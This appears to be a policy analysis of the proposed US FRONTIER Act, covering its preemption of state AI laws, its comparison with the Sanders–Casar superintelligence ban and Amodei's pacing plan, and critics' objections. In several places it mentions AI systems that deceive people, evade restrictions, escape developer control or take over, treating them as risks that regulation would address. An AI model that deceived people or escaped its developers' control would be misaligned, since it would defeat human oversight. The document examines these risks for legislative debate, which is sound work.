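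The bill's treatment of chatbot laws shows how much the sponsors narrowed the preemption. Bullock was unsure whether Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act would survive the June draft, because companies might have to retrain their models to comply. Under the bill, such laws usually fall outside the three subject areas. The exception for minors also protects them because, unlike the exception for deployment, it has no condition about model development.

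States could generally still require developers to disclose training data, because the bill covers information about training only when the disclosure relates to catastrophic risk. A law that helps writers find out whether a company trained on their books has a different purpose, so a state could keep it. But states probably could not make developers disclose whether they had trained on research about dangerous viruses.

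### Whether "new" spares existing laws

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, so its duties would not be "new" in the ordinary sense if Congress passed the bill a year later. California could argue that Congress would have left out "new" if it had wanted to end existing laws, because courts try to give every word in a statute some effect.

Developers would point to the words "adopt or enforce" and argue that, because a state enforces laws it has already adopted, Congress must have had at least some existing laws in mind. California could reply that "enforce" covers laws a state adopts after the federal one, or existing laws whose duties have not yet begun. The second reading would not help Illinois, whose audit requirement had not taken effect when Bullock wrote in July.

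"New" might also mean additional to what the federal law requires. A state could then keep a duty that matched a federal one but could not require more. Parts of SB 53 would remain in force, and courts would have to compare the two laws duty by duty.

The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office is the best evidence that the sponsors wanted to displace the existing laws, because it names those laws. But the summary repeats the phrase "new substantive obligations" without explaining it, and it is not part of the bill. Some judges give such documents little weight when the bill's text suggests a different reading.

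Even if the word "new" did not protect SB 53, part of the law might remain in force. The transparency area covers disclosure, but SB 53 also requires a developer to follow its published framework. California could argue that this duty is separate, and might try to hold a company to the framework it published under the federal law.

The sponsors probably meant to preempt existing state laws, but the text is unclear enough that the question could be litigated for years. Until the courts decided, a cautious developer would have to comply with both federal and state rules, which preemption is supposed to prevent. Congress could settle the question by deleting "new" or by stating that laws already in force remain valid.

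### Gaps that states could not fill

Section 9 would restrict states even where the bill imposes no federal duty. Birch, the invented company with no revenue, would not need a safety framework or an auditor under the bill. Neither California nor any other state could require either one, because section 9 protects anyone who trains an AI model, whatever the company's size or income.

The bill is less clear about models below its computing threshold. Section 9 refers to "an AI model" of any size, but the bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model. A state could argue that section 9 does not apply to a transparency or audit rule for smaller models, because such a rule does not concern catastrophic risk. The argument is good, but it depends on how two definitions interact, which the drafters may not have noticed.

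The incident-reporting area is much broader. It includes "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", with no limit to frontier models or catastrophic risk. Read literally, section 9 would bar a state from requiring developers of AI diagnostic tools to report errors that harmed patients, unless the law applied to medical devices generally. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) warns that drafting problems could extend the preemption to laws on AI safety for patients and consumers. The sponsors' heading for this area, "Frontier AI incident reporting", suggests they intended something narrower. Limiting the area to catastrophic risks from frontier models would fix the problem.

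Carson also objects that the preemption would take effect immediately, while the federal system would take years to build. The table shows how long each duty might lapse if the bill became law on 1 January 2027 and preempted the existing state laws that day.

| Duty | When the federal duty would begin | Possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report on each new model | 1 January 2027 | None |
| Report incidents to the Under Secretary | When the reporting system opens, due by 30 June 2027 | About six months |
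| Publish and follow a safety framework | 1 January 2028 | One year |
| Hire a compliance auditor | 1 January 2028 | Up to one year, if Illinois's duty would have begun sooner |

Companies would probably leave their current frameworks online during that year, but no government could clearly require them to. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Congress could do this by ending each type of state duty only when the matching federal one begins.

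The same approach would protect against a successful lawsuit. Nothing in the bill ends the preemption if a court strikes down the federal duties, for example by ruling that the IVO system gives private organizations too much government power. States would still be unable to require their own outside audits, and nobody would have to review whether the largest developers' safety measures were adequate.

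### California's plan for auditors inside AI companies

On 7 December 2026, California Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the kind of law that section 9 would block. Her bill, AB 1 (the ASSURE Act), would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more of them (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*).

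In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes AB 1 as a tougher version of SB 53 with "embedded evaluators and actual enforcement". AB 1 would lower the computing threshold to 10^25 operations, a tenth of the federal bill's. It would also count recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk, meaning AI systems helping to build more capable ones. Another section covers emergency shutdowns. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is co-sponsoring the proposal, which is unusual for that office.

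If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act before California put evaluators inside the leading developers, section 9 would almost certainly stop the state from doing so, because this would be a new duty on outside auditing and the evaluators would largely assess catastrophic risk.

Other parts of AB 1 might survive. California could argue that evaluators for models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations fall outside the federal bill's definition of catastrophic risk. It could make a similar argument about self-improvement, which the federal definition doesn't list. That second argument would be weaker if the state was concerned that an improved model might escape human control, because the federal definition covers a model that evades control and causes a disaster.

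Section 9 does not clearly forbid the shutdown power, because an order to shut down a model is not a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. The same applies to much of SB 27, which Josh Becker introduced in the state Senate on the same day. Mowshowitz says SB 27 would limit the share of computing power a company could use for AI research and could eventually limit how fast its models improved.

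States might therefore lose the power to send an auditor into a company but keep the power to stop it from training a model. The sponsors probably did not intend this. Developers would argue that the exception for deployment laws, which includes a condition about model development, shows that Congress expected states not to regulate development. They could also argue that a state shutdown order would interfere with the federal procedure in section 8. Courts can set aside a state law that obstructs a federal one, even if Congress did not expressly preempt it. The sponsors should make clear whether states may restrict the development of frontier models.

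If California passed AB 1 before Congress acted, its evaluator requirement would already exist, and whether the state could keep it would depend on the meaning of "new". That gives states a reason to legislate quickly.

### One national standard or a state backstop

Obernolte and Trahan argued for a national standard in their June Bloomberg Government op-ed, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. They said that companies build the most advanced systems in one state and sell them in all fifty, so protection should not depend on a person's zip code. In the bill announcement from Obernolte's office, Scott Peters contrasted its uniform standards with "a fifty-state patchwork".

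The three state laws so far have such similar transparency rules that a developer can write one framework and use most of it in all three states. Where deadlines differ, the developer can meet the shortest one.

Duplication would become a bigger problem if states began to supervise companies directly. Suppose California and New York each placed evaluators inside Cedar, the invented company in the top tier. Cedar would have to pay for both teams, and the teams might demand incompatible changes to the same safeguard. More outsiders would also have access to Cedar's model weights and security plans, which would make theft more likely. These problems are a much better reason to preempt state audits than to preempt state transparency rules.

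Bullock also argues that the federal government has far more staff and money for complex regulation than any state, and that only it can realistically manage serious threats to national security. He wants federal officials to start soon because they need time to develop expertise. This argument supports passing federal rules, but Congress could do that without displacing state ones.

The main argument against preemption is that Congress often fails to act. When the FRONTIER Act was introduced, three states had passed frontier safety laws and Congress had passed none. Mowshowitz, who supports both California proposals, writes that it is "no longer credible" to call for a federal bill to handle the problem instead.

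Bullock worried that even a good federal law could lock in the standards of 2026 while models became more dangerous, because state laws have been much easier to pass. He was criticizing a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years. The bill would displace fewer state laws, but permanently, so his criticism applies more strongly to the laws it would displace.

California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, and by December state legislators had responded by proposing to rewrite the law. If the FRONTIER Act had a similar gap, the Under Secretary might be able to fix it by regulation. If not, Congress would have to pass another law, and states could do little in the meantime.

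Congress can also learn from state laws, as it could from the California and Illinois laws that the bill borrows from. Ziosi argues that how California carries out SB 53 will affect AI policy across the United States and abroad. Some of California's choices may turn out badly, but a poor audit rule would be easier to correct in one state than nationally.

These arguments support a narrower preemption than the one in section 9. One national audit system is reasonable for companies that the federal government audits, but it is much harder to justify barring states from regulating a company such as Birch, which would have no federal auditor. Congress could limit preemption to developers and duties covered by a federal requirement in force, and make it expire after, say, five years unless renewed. Congress could also let states apply for permission to set stricter rules, as California has long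 been able to do for car emissions under the Clean Air Act.

### Which critics changed their position

Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, opposed the June draft because it considered the preemption too broad, but now supports the bill as "the best proposal (so far)", according to *ICYMI*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The office attributes the change to the narrower preemption.

Bullock also changed position. He had concluded that the draft as written would do more harm than good, solely because of its preemption. But he also said that replacing state rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting with strong federal rules on the same subjects would be "a very reasonable compromise". Section 9 comes close to that compromise, and he praised the bill highly while noting that it still had flaws.

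Others were only partly satisfied. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, called the bill "meaningfully better" than the draft but said important issues remained, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Encode co-sponsors AB 1, whose central requirement the federal bill would probably block. Nat Purser of the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, who had concerns about the draft, welcomed the narrower preemption but still wanted changes to the text.

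ARI still opposes the preemption. Carson acknowledged that the sponsors had dealt with some critical concerns, but said the clause left "a serious hole" in oversight. The draft had limited the preemption to three years, and Carson now objects that the bill would restrict states permanently.

The positions of some other critics are less clear. The Alliance for Secure AI objected to the draft's preemption. In an August article in Fortune (2026), it called the FRONTIER Act a comprehensive federal framework and said that it advocates both federal and state safety laws, but those statements don't make clear whether it accepts section 9. The Tech Oversight Project and Public Citizen opposed the draft, according to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*. Neither is among the favorable reactions that Trahan's office published after the bill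 was introduced.

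## How the bill differs from a ban on superintelligence

The FRONTIER Act would let a company build AI of any ability, provided it managed and reported the risks. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would forbid some systems no matter how careful their developers are.

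### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Superintelligence usually means AI that is much more capable than people. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the Sanders–Casar bill counts a system as superintelligent if it outperforms people in most cognitive domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined it more broadly, including systems that only matched human performance across "a broad range" of tasks.

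A second prohibition covers much more. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), they include the ability to:

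- automate AI research and development, or greatly accelerate it
- get around restrictions to hack into computers
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive people
- modify its own functions

A single trait is enough for the ban to apply to a system, even if the system never leaves the company. Because the ban covers possession and funding, it could also apply to a university that kept a downloaded copy of such a model or an investor who paid for its training. The FRONTIER Act places almost all its duties on developers and the organizations that check them.

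The Sanders–Casar bill would also immediately pause work on "advanced AI", meaning systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold and low enough to cover a model like GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Government departments are seldom fully staffed, so the pause could last for years if this condition were read literally. A president who wanted the pause to continue could also leave posts empty.

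After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public. The department would also monitor models for dangerous abilities and supervise the removal of those abilities. If anyone built a superintelligence, the department would supervise its destruction.

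Violators of the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and Reason notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Companies could face the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution. Sanders and Casar compare these penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The FRONTIER Act allows prison terms of up to ten years, and only for willfully defying an emergency order.

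The ban's sponsors base their case partly on companies' past promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes commitments by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if their models became too dangerous for their safeguards. It argues that none of the three has taken meaningful steps to honor them. The FRONTIER Act would make such a promise binding only until the company removed it from its safety framework.

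### A narrower ban on self-improvement

In November, Casar proposed a smaller bill for the next Congress that would ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, which then does the same. He told the podcast *Machine Gods* that this "skinny bill" might attract some Republicans. He described the ban as a restriction to keep until people have better control of the situation, so it might be temporary.

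Casar pointed to the broader bill when asked how the ban would work, but Reason found that bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it.

A ban on using AI for AI research and development would be hard to define because AI already does much of that work. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* reports that AI systems completed 26% of Anthropic's internal research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. A ban on any AI contribution would stop programmers at AI companies from using ordinary coding assistants. A ban that applied only when AI did all the work would probably take effect too late, because progress could speed up greatly before then.

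Congress could instead limit how much AI speeds up a company's progress. Anthropic already uses a test of this kind in its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets the threshold when its progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it already has.

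### The two bills compared

| | FRONTIER Act | Sanders–Casar bill |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a restriction | A finding by the Secretary of Commerce that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk | Superintelligence, any precursor trait, or training with at least 10^25 operations |
| What is allowed by default | Training, using and releasing any model | No work on advanced AI during the pause; afterwards, only what the department permits |
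| Who must prove what | The government must justify a suspension | A company must win approval before release; prosecutors must still prove a crime |
| How long a restriction lasts | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | The bans are permanent; the pause lasts until the department is ready |
| What happens abroad | The duties cover foreign developers that operate in US commerce | The government must seek international agreements and use tools such as export controls |

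The FRONTIER Act therefore normally lets a developer release a new model even if nobody can tell whether it is safe. The Sanders–Casar bill would instead let the department refuse approval until the company provided better evidence. It would prohibit superintelligence and the precursor traits regardless of any evidence of safety.

### One model under each bill

Suppose Cedar, the invented company in the FRONTIER Act's top tier, wants to train a model called Juniper with 10^27 operations. Juniper would be more capable than any model now on the market, and Cedar expects it to double the speed of the company's AI research.

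Under the FRONTIER Act, Cedar would not need permission to train Juniper. Its safety framework would have to explain how the company decides whether to use a model internally, but the bill does not list faster AI research as a catastrophic risk. Cedar would have to consider faster research only if it made one of the listed disasters more likely, for example by producing a successor that could escape Cedar's control.

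Cedar finishes training Juniper, decides that the risk is acceptable and uses Juniper to help develop its next model. Cedar might not have to tell the Under Secretary for up to three months, and its IVO might not report for six. If Juniper doubled the speed of Cedar's research, Cedar could make a year's progress in the six months between IVO reports. If the IVO then advised Cedar to stop using Juniper for research, Cedar could refuse. The Secretary could suspend that use, but only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Without such a finding, Cedar could release Juniper to the public as long as it published a model report.

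Under the Sanders–Casar bill, Cedar could not start training during the pause. Afterwards, it would need a charter and have to submit its plan for Juniper. The department would have to reject the plan, because a model that doubles the speed of AI research has a forbidden trait. Better safeguards would not help Cedar unless they removed that ability.

Now suppose Cedar did not expect Juniper to have this ability and discovered it after training. Cedar would already possess a banned system. Its executives might avoid prison if they had taken reasonable care, but it would be hard to argue that they had if Cedar's previous model had also accelerated its research. The department could supervise the removal of the ability, though it might be difficult to make a model worse at AI research while leaving it good at programming and mathematics.

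This would give Cedar a reason not to look closely for forbidden traits. Deliberately avoiding a test might itself be reckless, but a prosecutor would have to show that Cedar knew it was taking a serious risk. The Sanders–Casar bill would work better if it protected companies that promptly reported an unexpected ability and stopped using the model.

Casar's narrower ban would probably let Cedar train Juniper and sell it for other work, but not use it to build a successor. Cedar would also have to stop its customers from using Juniper to build their own models, because otherwise a rival could buy access and use Juniper in a way that Cedar couldn't.

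### Whether auditing assumes that a safe method exists

An audit depends on knowing what makes something safe, and supporters of a ban argue that nobody has that knowledge about superintelligence. A Sanders bill on data centers (U.S. Senate, 2026) quotes a statement in which the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and other technology leaders called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support.

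Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend), wants to pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months. If he is right, the FRONTIER Act's first IVO reports, which might not arrive until 2029, would come far too late.

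These arguments are about superintelligence in general, but they also show a weakness in the FRONTIER Act. Auditors still have no agreed test for loss of control, so a favorable report on a system like Juniper might mean only that the IVO's tests missed the danger.

However, an audit does not have to assume that a system can be made safe. An IVO could report that Juniper's safeguards were inadequate, or that nobody knew how to test them, but Cedar could carry on anyway. Congress could answer much of this objection without a permanent ban by forbidding the most dangerous uses of a model until an IVO had enough evidence to approve them.

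The Hinton–Bengio statement also leaves room for such approval, because it would let a prohibition end once scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public supported it. The Sanders–Casar ban has no such condition. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, opposes the proposal partly for this reason. He supports a new AI agency and thinks a pause of several years may be necessary, but objects to a permanent ban by one country. Marcus was responding to the September announcement, before the full text came out, but the ban is still permanent in the bill as introduced.

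### An irreversible gamble

Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems, supports the ban because superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong" and "we shouldn't be playing such games". *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) also quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking personally, who thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome on the current path.

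This is a serious problem for the FRONTIER Act's standard, which requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. If each life is valued at $10 million, a disaster that killed all eight billion people would cost $80 quadrillion. A model with $50 billion in benefits would pass only if its chance of causing extinction was below about 1 in 1.6 million, a strict limit.

But a superintelligence might bring far greater benefits. If they were worth $100 trillion, roughly what the world economy produces in a year, any chance of extinction below 1 in 800 would pass the test. The calculation also ignores future generations, and nobody would be left to correct a mistake after an extinction.

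The Under Secretary might be able to reduce this problem by requiring IVOs to give extra weight to irreversible harm. A fixed limit on the chance of human extinction would be clearer. But Congress would probably have to add it, because a limit that applied regardless of benefits would conflict with the bill's definition.

Casar makes a related criticism of voluntary industry commitments, which he says companies set according to their own tolerance for risk. That "is not how this works in any other industry," he said, according to Roll Call. He exaggerates, since companies can sell most products without prior approval, though drugs and airliners do require it. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would still largely choose their own risk thresholds.

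### Whether the ban would outlaw existing AI

Del Schlangen argues in Reason that the Sanders–Casar bill would criminalize today's AI for what future AI might do. The sponsors said in their press release that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, both of which are on the bill's list of forbidden traits.

The evidence mostly supports Schlangen. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025, and it attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. GovAI reports that OpenAI's systems routinely complete research tasks that would take the company's staff days. Almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie on request, so the trait of being able to deceive people could apply to nearly every model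 on the market.

Supporters could reply that current models are already dangerous enough to restrict, and the Hugging Face attack is a good example. But Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he looks forward to "medical breakthroughs" from AI. If every leading model has a forbidden trait, the new department would have few capable systems to charter.

Congress could fix much of this by replacing the list of abilities with measured levels of each ability. For example, giving a chemistry student slightly better advice is very different from guiding a novice through making a nerve agent. The department would need tests to tell such levels apart, and IVOs still lack most of these tests.

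### Whether other countries would take the lead

President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", using "superintelligence" to mean AI in general. By that reasoning, an American ban would let China take the lead. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory U.S. pause without an international agreement.

Earlier in 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

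The concern is reasonable. If Moonshot's Kimi K3 was close to the best American models in July, a pause of a year or two could give Chinese developers enough time to pass American ones. Export controls might slow them but wouldn't necessarily stop them. The FRONTIER Act avoids most of this problem because it rarely delays a model.

But winning the race helps a country only if it can control what it builds. If Scholz is right about the likely outcome, an American superintelligence would be as dangerous to Americans as a Chinese one. So people who expect developers to keep control have much more reason to worry about China's lead than people who expect developers to lose control.

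An international agreement would reduce both dangers. The Sanders–Casar bill would require the new department to work with the State Department to pursue one, and lawmakers in Britain have their own bill to ban superintelligence (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). China's participation would matter more than Britain's. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has called for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI also wants a verifiable deal between Trump and Xi Jinping, but considers a "more measured approach" than the Sanders–Casar ban necessary.

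### Whether audits would supply evidence for a later ban

Audits could help provide the better evidence Congress might need before it outlaws a valuable technology, and the checks other countries would need to confirm that American companies were obeying a ban.

In 2025, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill with a similar purpose. It would have set up a federal testing program to help Congress judge whether AI systems might reach superintelligence or escape human control. If superintelligence seemed likely, the program would have developed options for preventing or managing it, possibly including nationalization.

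The research organization RAND also recommends that the United States prepare for several possible policies, because nobody yet knows which strategy will be best. It advises building both expertise in regulating AI and technology for verifying international agreements, according to Clark's summary in *Import AI 473* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act would develop some of this expertise, but would do less than Hawley's bill to turn evidence into a decision. The IVO reports would go to the Under Secretary, and the yearly report to Congress would cover only anonymized incidents. Nobody would have to tell Congress how close a company was to superintelligence, or how much its models were accelerating research.

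A short amendment could require IVOs to measure this acceleration at every very large developer and the Under Secretary to report the results to Congress. METR has shown that this can be measured, though its investigation of Anthropic took months and required extensive access to the company.

The case for auditing first is weakest on timing. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That projection could easily be wrong, but waiting until 2029 for evidence is also a gamble.

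### Amodei's plan

Amodei, who opposes a general pause, proposed a plan that falls between the two bills in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026. The plan would require frontier companies to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and have evaluators work inside them. The government could block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

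| | FRONTIER Act | Amodei's plan | Sanders–Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a stronger model | Allowed unless the Secretary suspends it | Allowed unless the government blocks it as too risky | Forbidden during the pause, then only with a charter and no precursor traits |
| Using that model to build the next one | Allowed, with regular reports on the risks | Allowed after a wait | Forbidden if it greatly accelerates the work |
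| Outside checks | Yearly compliance audits and IVO reports at least every six months | Mandatory testing, with evaluators inside companies | Monitoring and approval by the new department |
| General pause | No | No | Yes |

The waiting period addresses the problem Juniper poses. Cedar could train the model, but evaluators would have two or three months to study it before it started changing Cedar's research. That is probably enough time for the most limited of the four audit levels that Brundage and colleagues describe, but it may be too little for the next one.

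For the wait to be useful, the government would need the power to extend it if the evaluators found a serious danger on day 80. The law would also have to define a "much stronger" model, or Cedar could avoid the wait by introducing many small improvements.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Anthropic, one of the leaders, could benefit if new rules held back its rivals. But the wait would hurt the leading companies most, because only they have much stronger models to put to work. The fixed costs of testing are more likely to burden smaller competitors, but Congress could limit the testing duties to companies in the FRONTIER Act's top tier.

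### Whether Congress could pass both

A ban and the FRONTIER Act could coexist. Congress could forbid a small class of systems and regulate the rest through audits, incident reports and emergency orders. A ban would make auditors more necessary, because someone would have to check whether a company's secret models violated it.

As written, the two bills would conflict and overlap. An IVO that held a copy of Juniper for testing might violate the ban by "possessing" a system with a precursor trait. Two federal offices would supervise the same companies. A model prohibited by the ban would remain illegal even if an IVO found that its benefits outweighed its risks.

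Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act could also interfere with a ban on superintelligence, as it could with the AI Kill Switch Act. Cedar could argue that the Department of Artificial Intelligence had no power to shut Juniper down unless the ban expressly referred to section 8. Congress would need to add that reference, exempt authorized testers from the possession ban and put one office in charge.

A narrow limit on self-improvement would be easier to add to the FRONTIER Act. An IVO could measure how much a model accelerated its developer's research, though government evaluators would have to do this at first because no IVOs exist yet. If the acceleration exceeded a set level, the developer would have to stop using the model for that work until the Under Secretary approved its safeguards. The limit would need regular review. If the level matched Anthropic's own threshold and Cotra is right, the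 restriction would already apply to Anthropic.

Neither bill is likely to pass soon. Cappelletti gave the Sanders–Casar bill little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress, and both bills will lapse when this Congress ends. Casar hopes to pass the narrower ban in the next Congress.

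## The case for and against federal oversight of this kind

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act think Congress should start with audits and incident reports and improve the system later. Critics doubt that the system would work, or think it addresses the wrong harms. Many of these critics were responding to the June draft, so some of their objections no longer apply, and they have no known position on the bill.

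### Starting before a crisis

Bullock, who argued that states lack the capacity to manage serious AI risks, also warned in the article on the June draft that AI could have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two. The federal government might then have to intervene heavily, and Bullock said officials need to start now because they can't learn such complex work in a few months.

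The shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June supports this argument, because the Commerce Department had to improvise with an export law. Bullock expects that, without a statute, the executive branch will keep handling dangers case by case, increasingly through the security agencies.

Congress could build some of this skill without regulating anyone by giving more money to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests models. King wants Congress to do that and pass the bill. But an office that only tested models would learn little about how companies make decisions or what they run internally. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, supports the bill partly because it would give the government "actual insight" into the companies, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

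Bullock's argument fits the draft better than it fits the bill, because the draft would have funded and expanded the Center. The bill leaves most of the technical work to IVOs, and officials who only read others' assessments might never learn to conduct assessments themselves.

Bullock also argues that a law would be useful even if the Commerce Department ran it badly at first, because the powers would already exist when a serious incident created the political will to use them. This argument applies to the bill too, especially its emergency orders. Until then, though, a badly run system could reassure the public without making anyone safer.

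### Flexible methods and fixed limits

King thinks the bill would stay useful because IVOs could update their tests as AI changes. A later Congress could replace the few lines that depend on today's models, such as the computing threshold, and keep the rest. Samuel Hammond, King's colleague at the Foundation for American Innovation, says IVOs would make the system "adaptive in a way static rules never could".

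In a statement opposing preemption, Rob Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, predicted that modest federal rules would "quickly grow stale and likely not be updated". The statement appears in a post by Adam Billen of Encode.

King is right about testing methods. An IVO could adopt a better test for biological weapons without waiting for Congress. But it could not add a new kind of disaster to the definition of catastrophic risk, and the Under Secretary could not lower the computing threshold. Only Congress could make those changes, and Weissman has good reason to doubt that it would make them quickly.

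### Whether a narrow bill can pass

Two of the bill's Democratic sponsors argue that Congress should pass what it can now. Scott Peters said in July that "the window to get AI policy right is closing" and that he had backed the draft to develop a better bill. Suhas Subramanyam wanted a bill that "can actually pass this Congress", with more laws to follow, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

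The public seems to want more AI regulation. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in which 65% of Americans, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The survey did not cover this bill, but it suggests that voters in both parties would accept one like it.

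Members of Congress from both parties raised objections in June. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Ted Lieu, a member of the House Democratic leadership, said the draft would not work because "there's a lot of issues it does not cover". Columbia Gorge News reported that the House Democratic Commission on AI planned to propose its own framework by the end of the year.

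Narrowing the bill may have helped with members like Roy, since the bill would now displace fewer state laws. But it doesn't address Lieu's objection, because the bill covers fewer issues than the draft did. Even after the changes, Bullock called passing this kind of legislation "a pretty heavy lift". He had noted in his article on the draft that neither lead sponsor appeared to have the backing of party leaders.

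### Trade secrets and cost

NetChoice's concern that the draft's audits could expose trade secrets also applies to the bill. The confidentiality rules and redactions in the House text would reduce that risk, and the Under Secretary would also have to create a secure process for handling IVO reports.

Some risk would remain. There are only about five very large developers, so an IVO might work for two direct rivals and know the secrets of both. Its staff could also later join a competitor. The Under Secretary could require separate teams for rival customers, in addition to the waiting periods that Brundage and colleagues recommend. Companies already accept some of this risk, as OpenAI did when it let outside researchers work on its premises after the Hugging Face attack.

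There is no known official estimate of what the bill would cost companies or the government. The Congressional Budget Office normally produces one only after a committee approves a bill. The nearest figure for the government's costs is the $100 million a year that the draft would have authorized for the Center, which had different duties.

A rough calculation suggests that audits would be cheap for the largest companies. Suppose Cedar, the invented company in the top tier, pays for 60 full-time assessors at $500,000 each per year, including overheads. The total would be $30 million, or 0.6% of the $5 billion that Cedar spends on AI development each year. Even if audits cost five times as much, they would take only 3%.

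The time audits take from staff may matter more. The people best able to answer an auditor's questions are often the company's own safety researchers, who would have less time to test models. The bill would not usually delay a launch, because neither kind of audit has to finish before a company releases a model.

### Whether the rules favor the largest companies

Regulation often helps big companies, because they can spread the cost over more sales. A $2 million compliance audit would be 1.5% of yearly revenue for Alder, the invented middle-tier company, while Cedar's $30 million would be only 0.3% of its own.

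The sponsors respond by pointing to the bill's three tiers, which exempt the smallest developers from audits. A company in Alder's position spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year on AI, so a $2 million audit is unlikely to put it out of business.

This objection is therefore fairly weak against the audits but stronger against the fines, whose maximum is the same for Alder and Cedar.

### Whether the Commerce Department would enforce the law

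J.B. Branch of Public Citizen said the draft would be "just words on paper" without federal workers to enforce it, according to the Washington Examiner. This problem is more serious for the bill, which authorizes no budget for the new office.

Congress could extend the bill's registration fee to cover all of the office's work, much as drug companies' fees help pay for drug reviews. If the office needed $100 million a year and the five very large developers shared the cost equally, each would pay $20 million.

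Money would not help if the Secretary of Commerce had little interest in the law, a concern Bullock raised about Howard Lutnick when discussing the draft. The bill would let the Secretary appoint the Under Secretary without requiring Senate confirmation. A confirmation vote would let senators reject a nominee who did not intend to enforce the law.

The bill has some protection against inaction. It sets deadlines for the main rules, and a court can order an agency that misses such a deadline to issue the rules, though these cases are slow. State attorneys general could also sue developers. But the U.S. Attorney General could take over their cases, and nobody could force an unwilling Under Secretary to read an IVO report carefully.

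### Workers, children and consumers

Labor unions opposed the entire June draft. Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers and Sara Nelson of the Association of Flight Attendants gave it a "hard no" and called it a giveaway to the industry "at the expense of American workers". Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said it traded away state laws on child safety, civil rights and consumer protection "for nothing in return".

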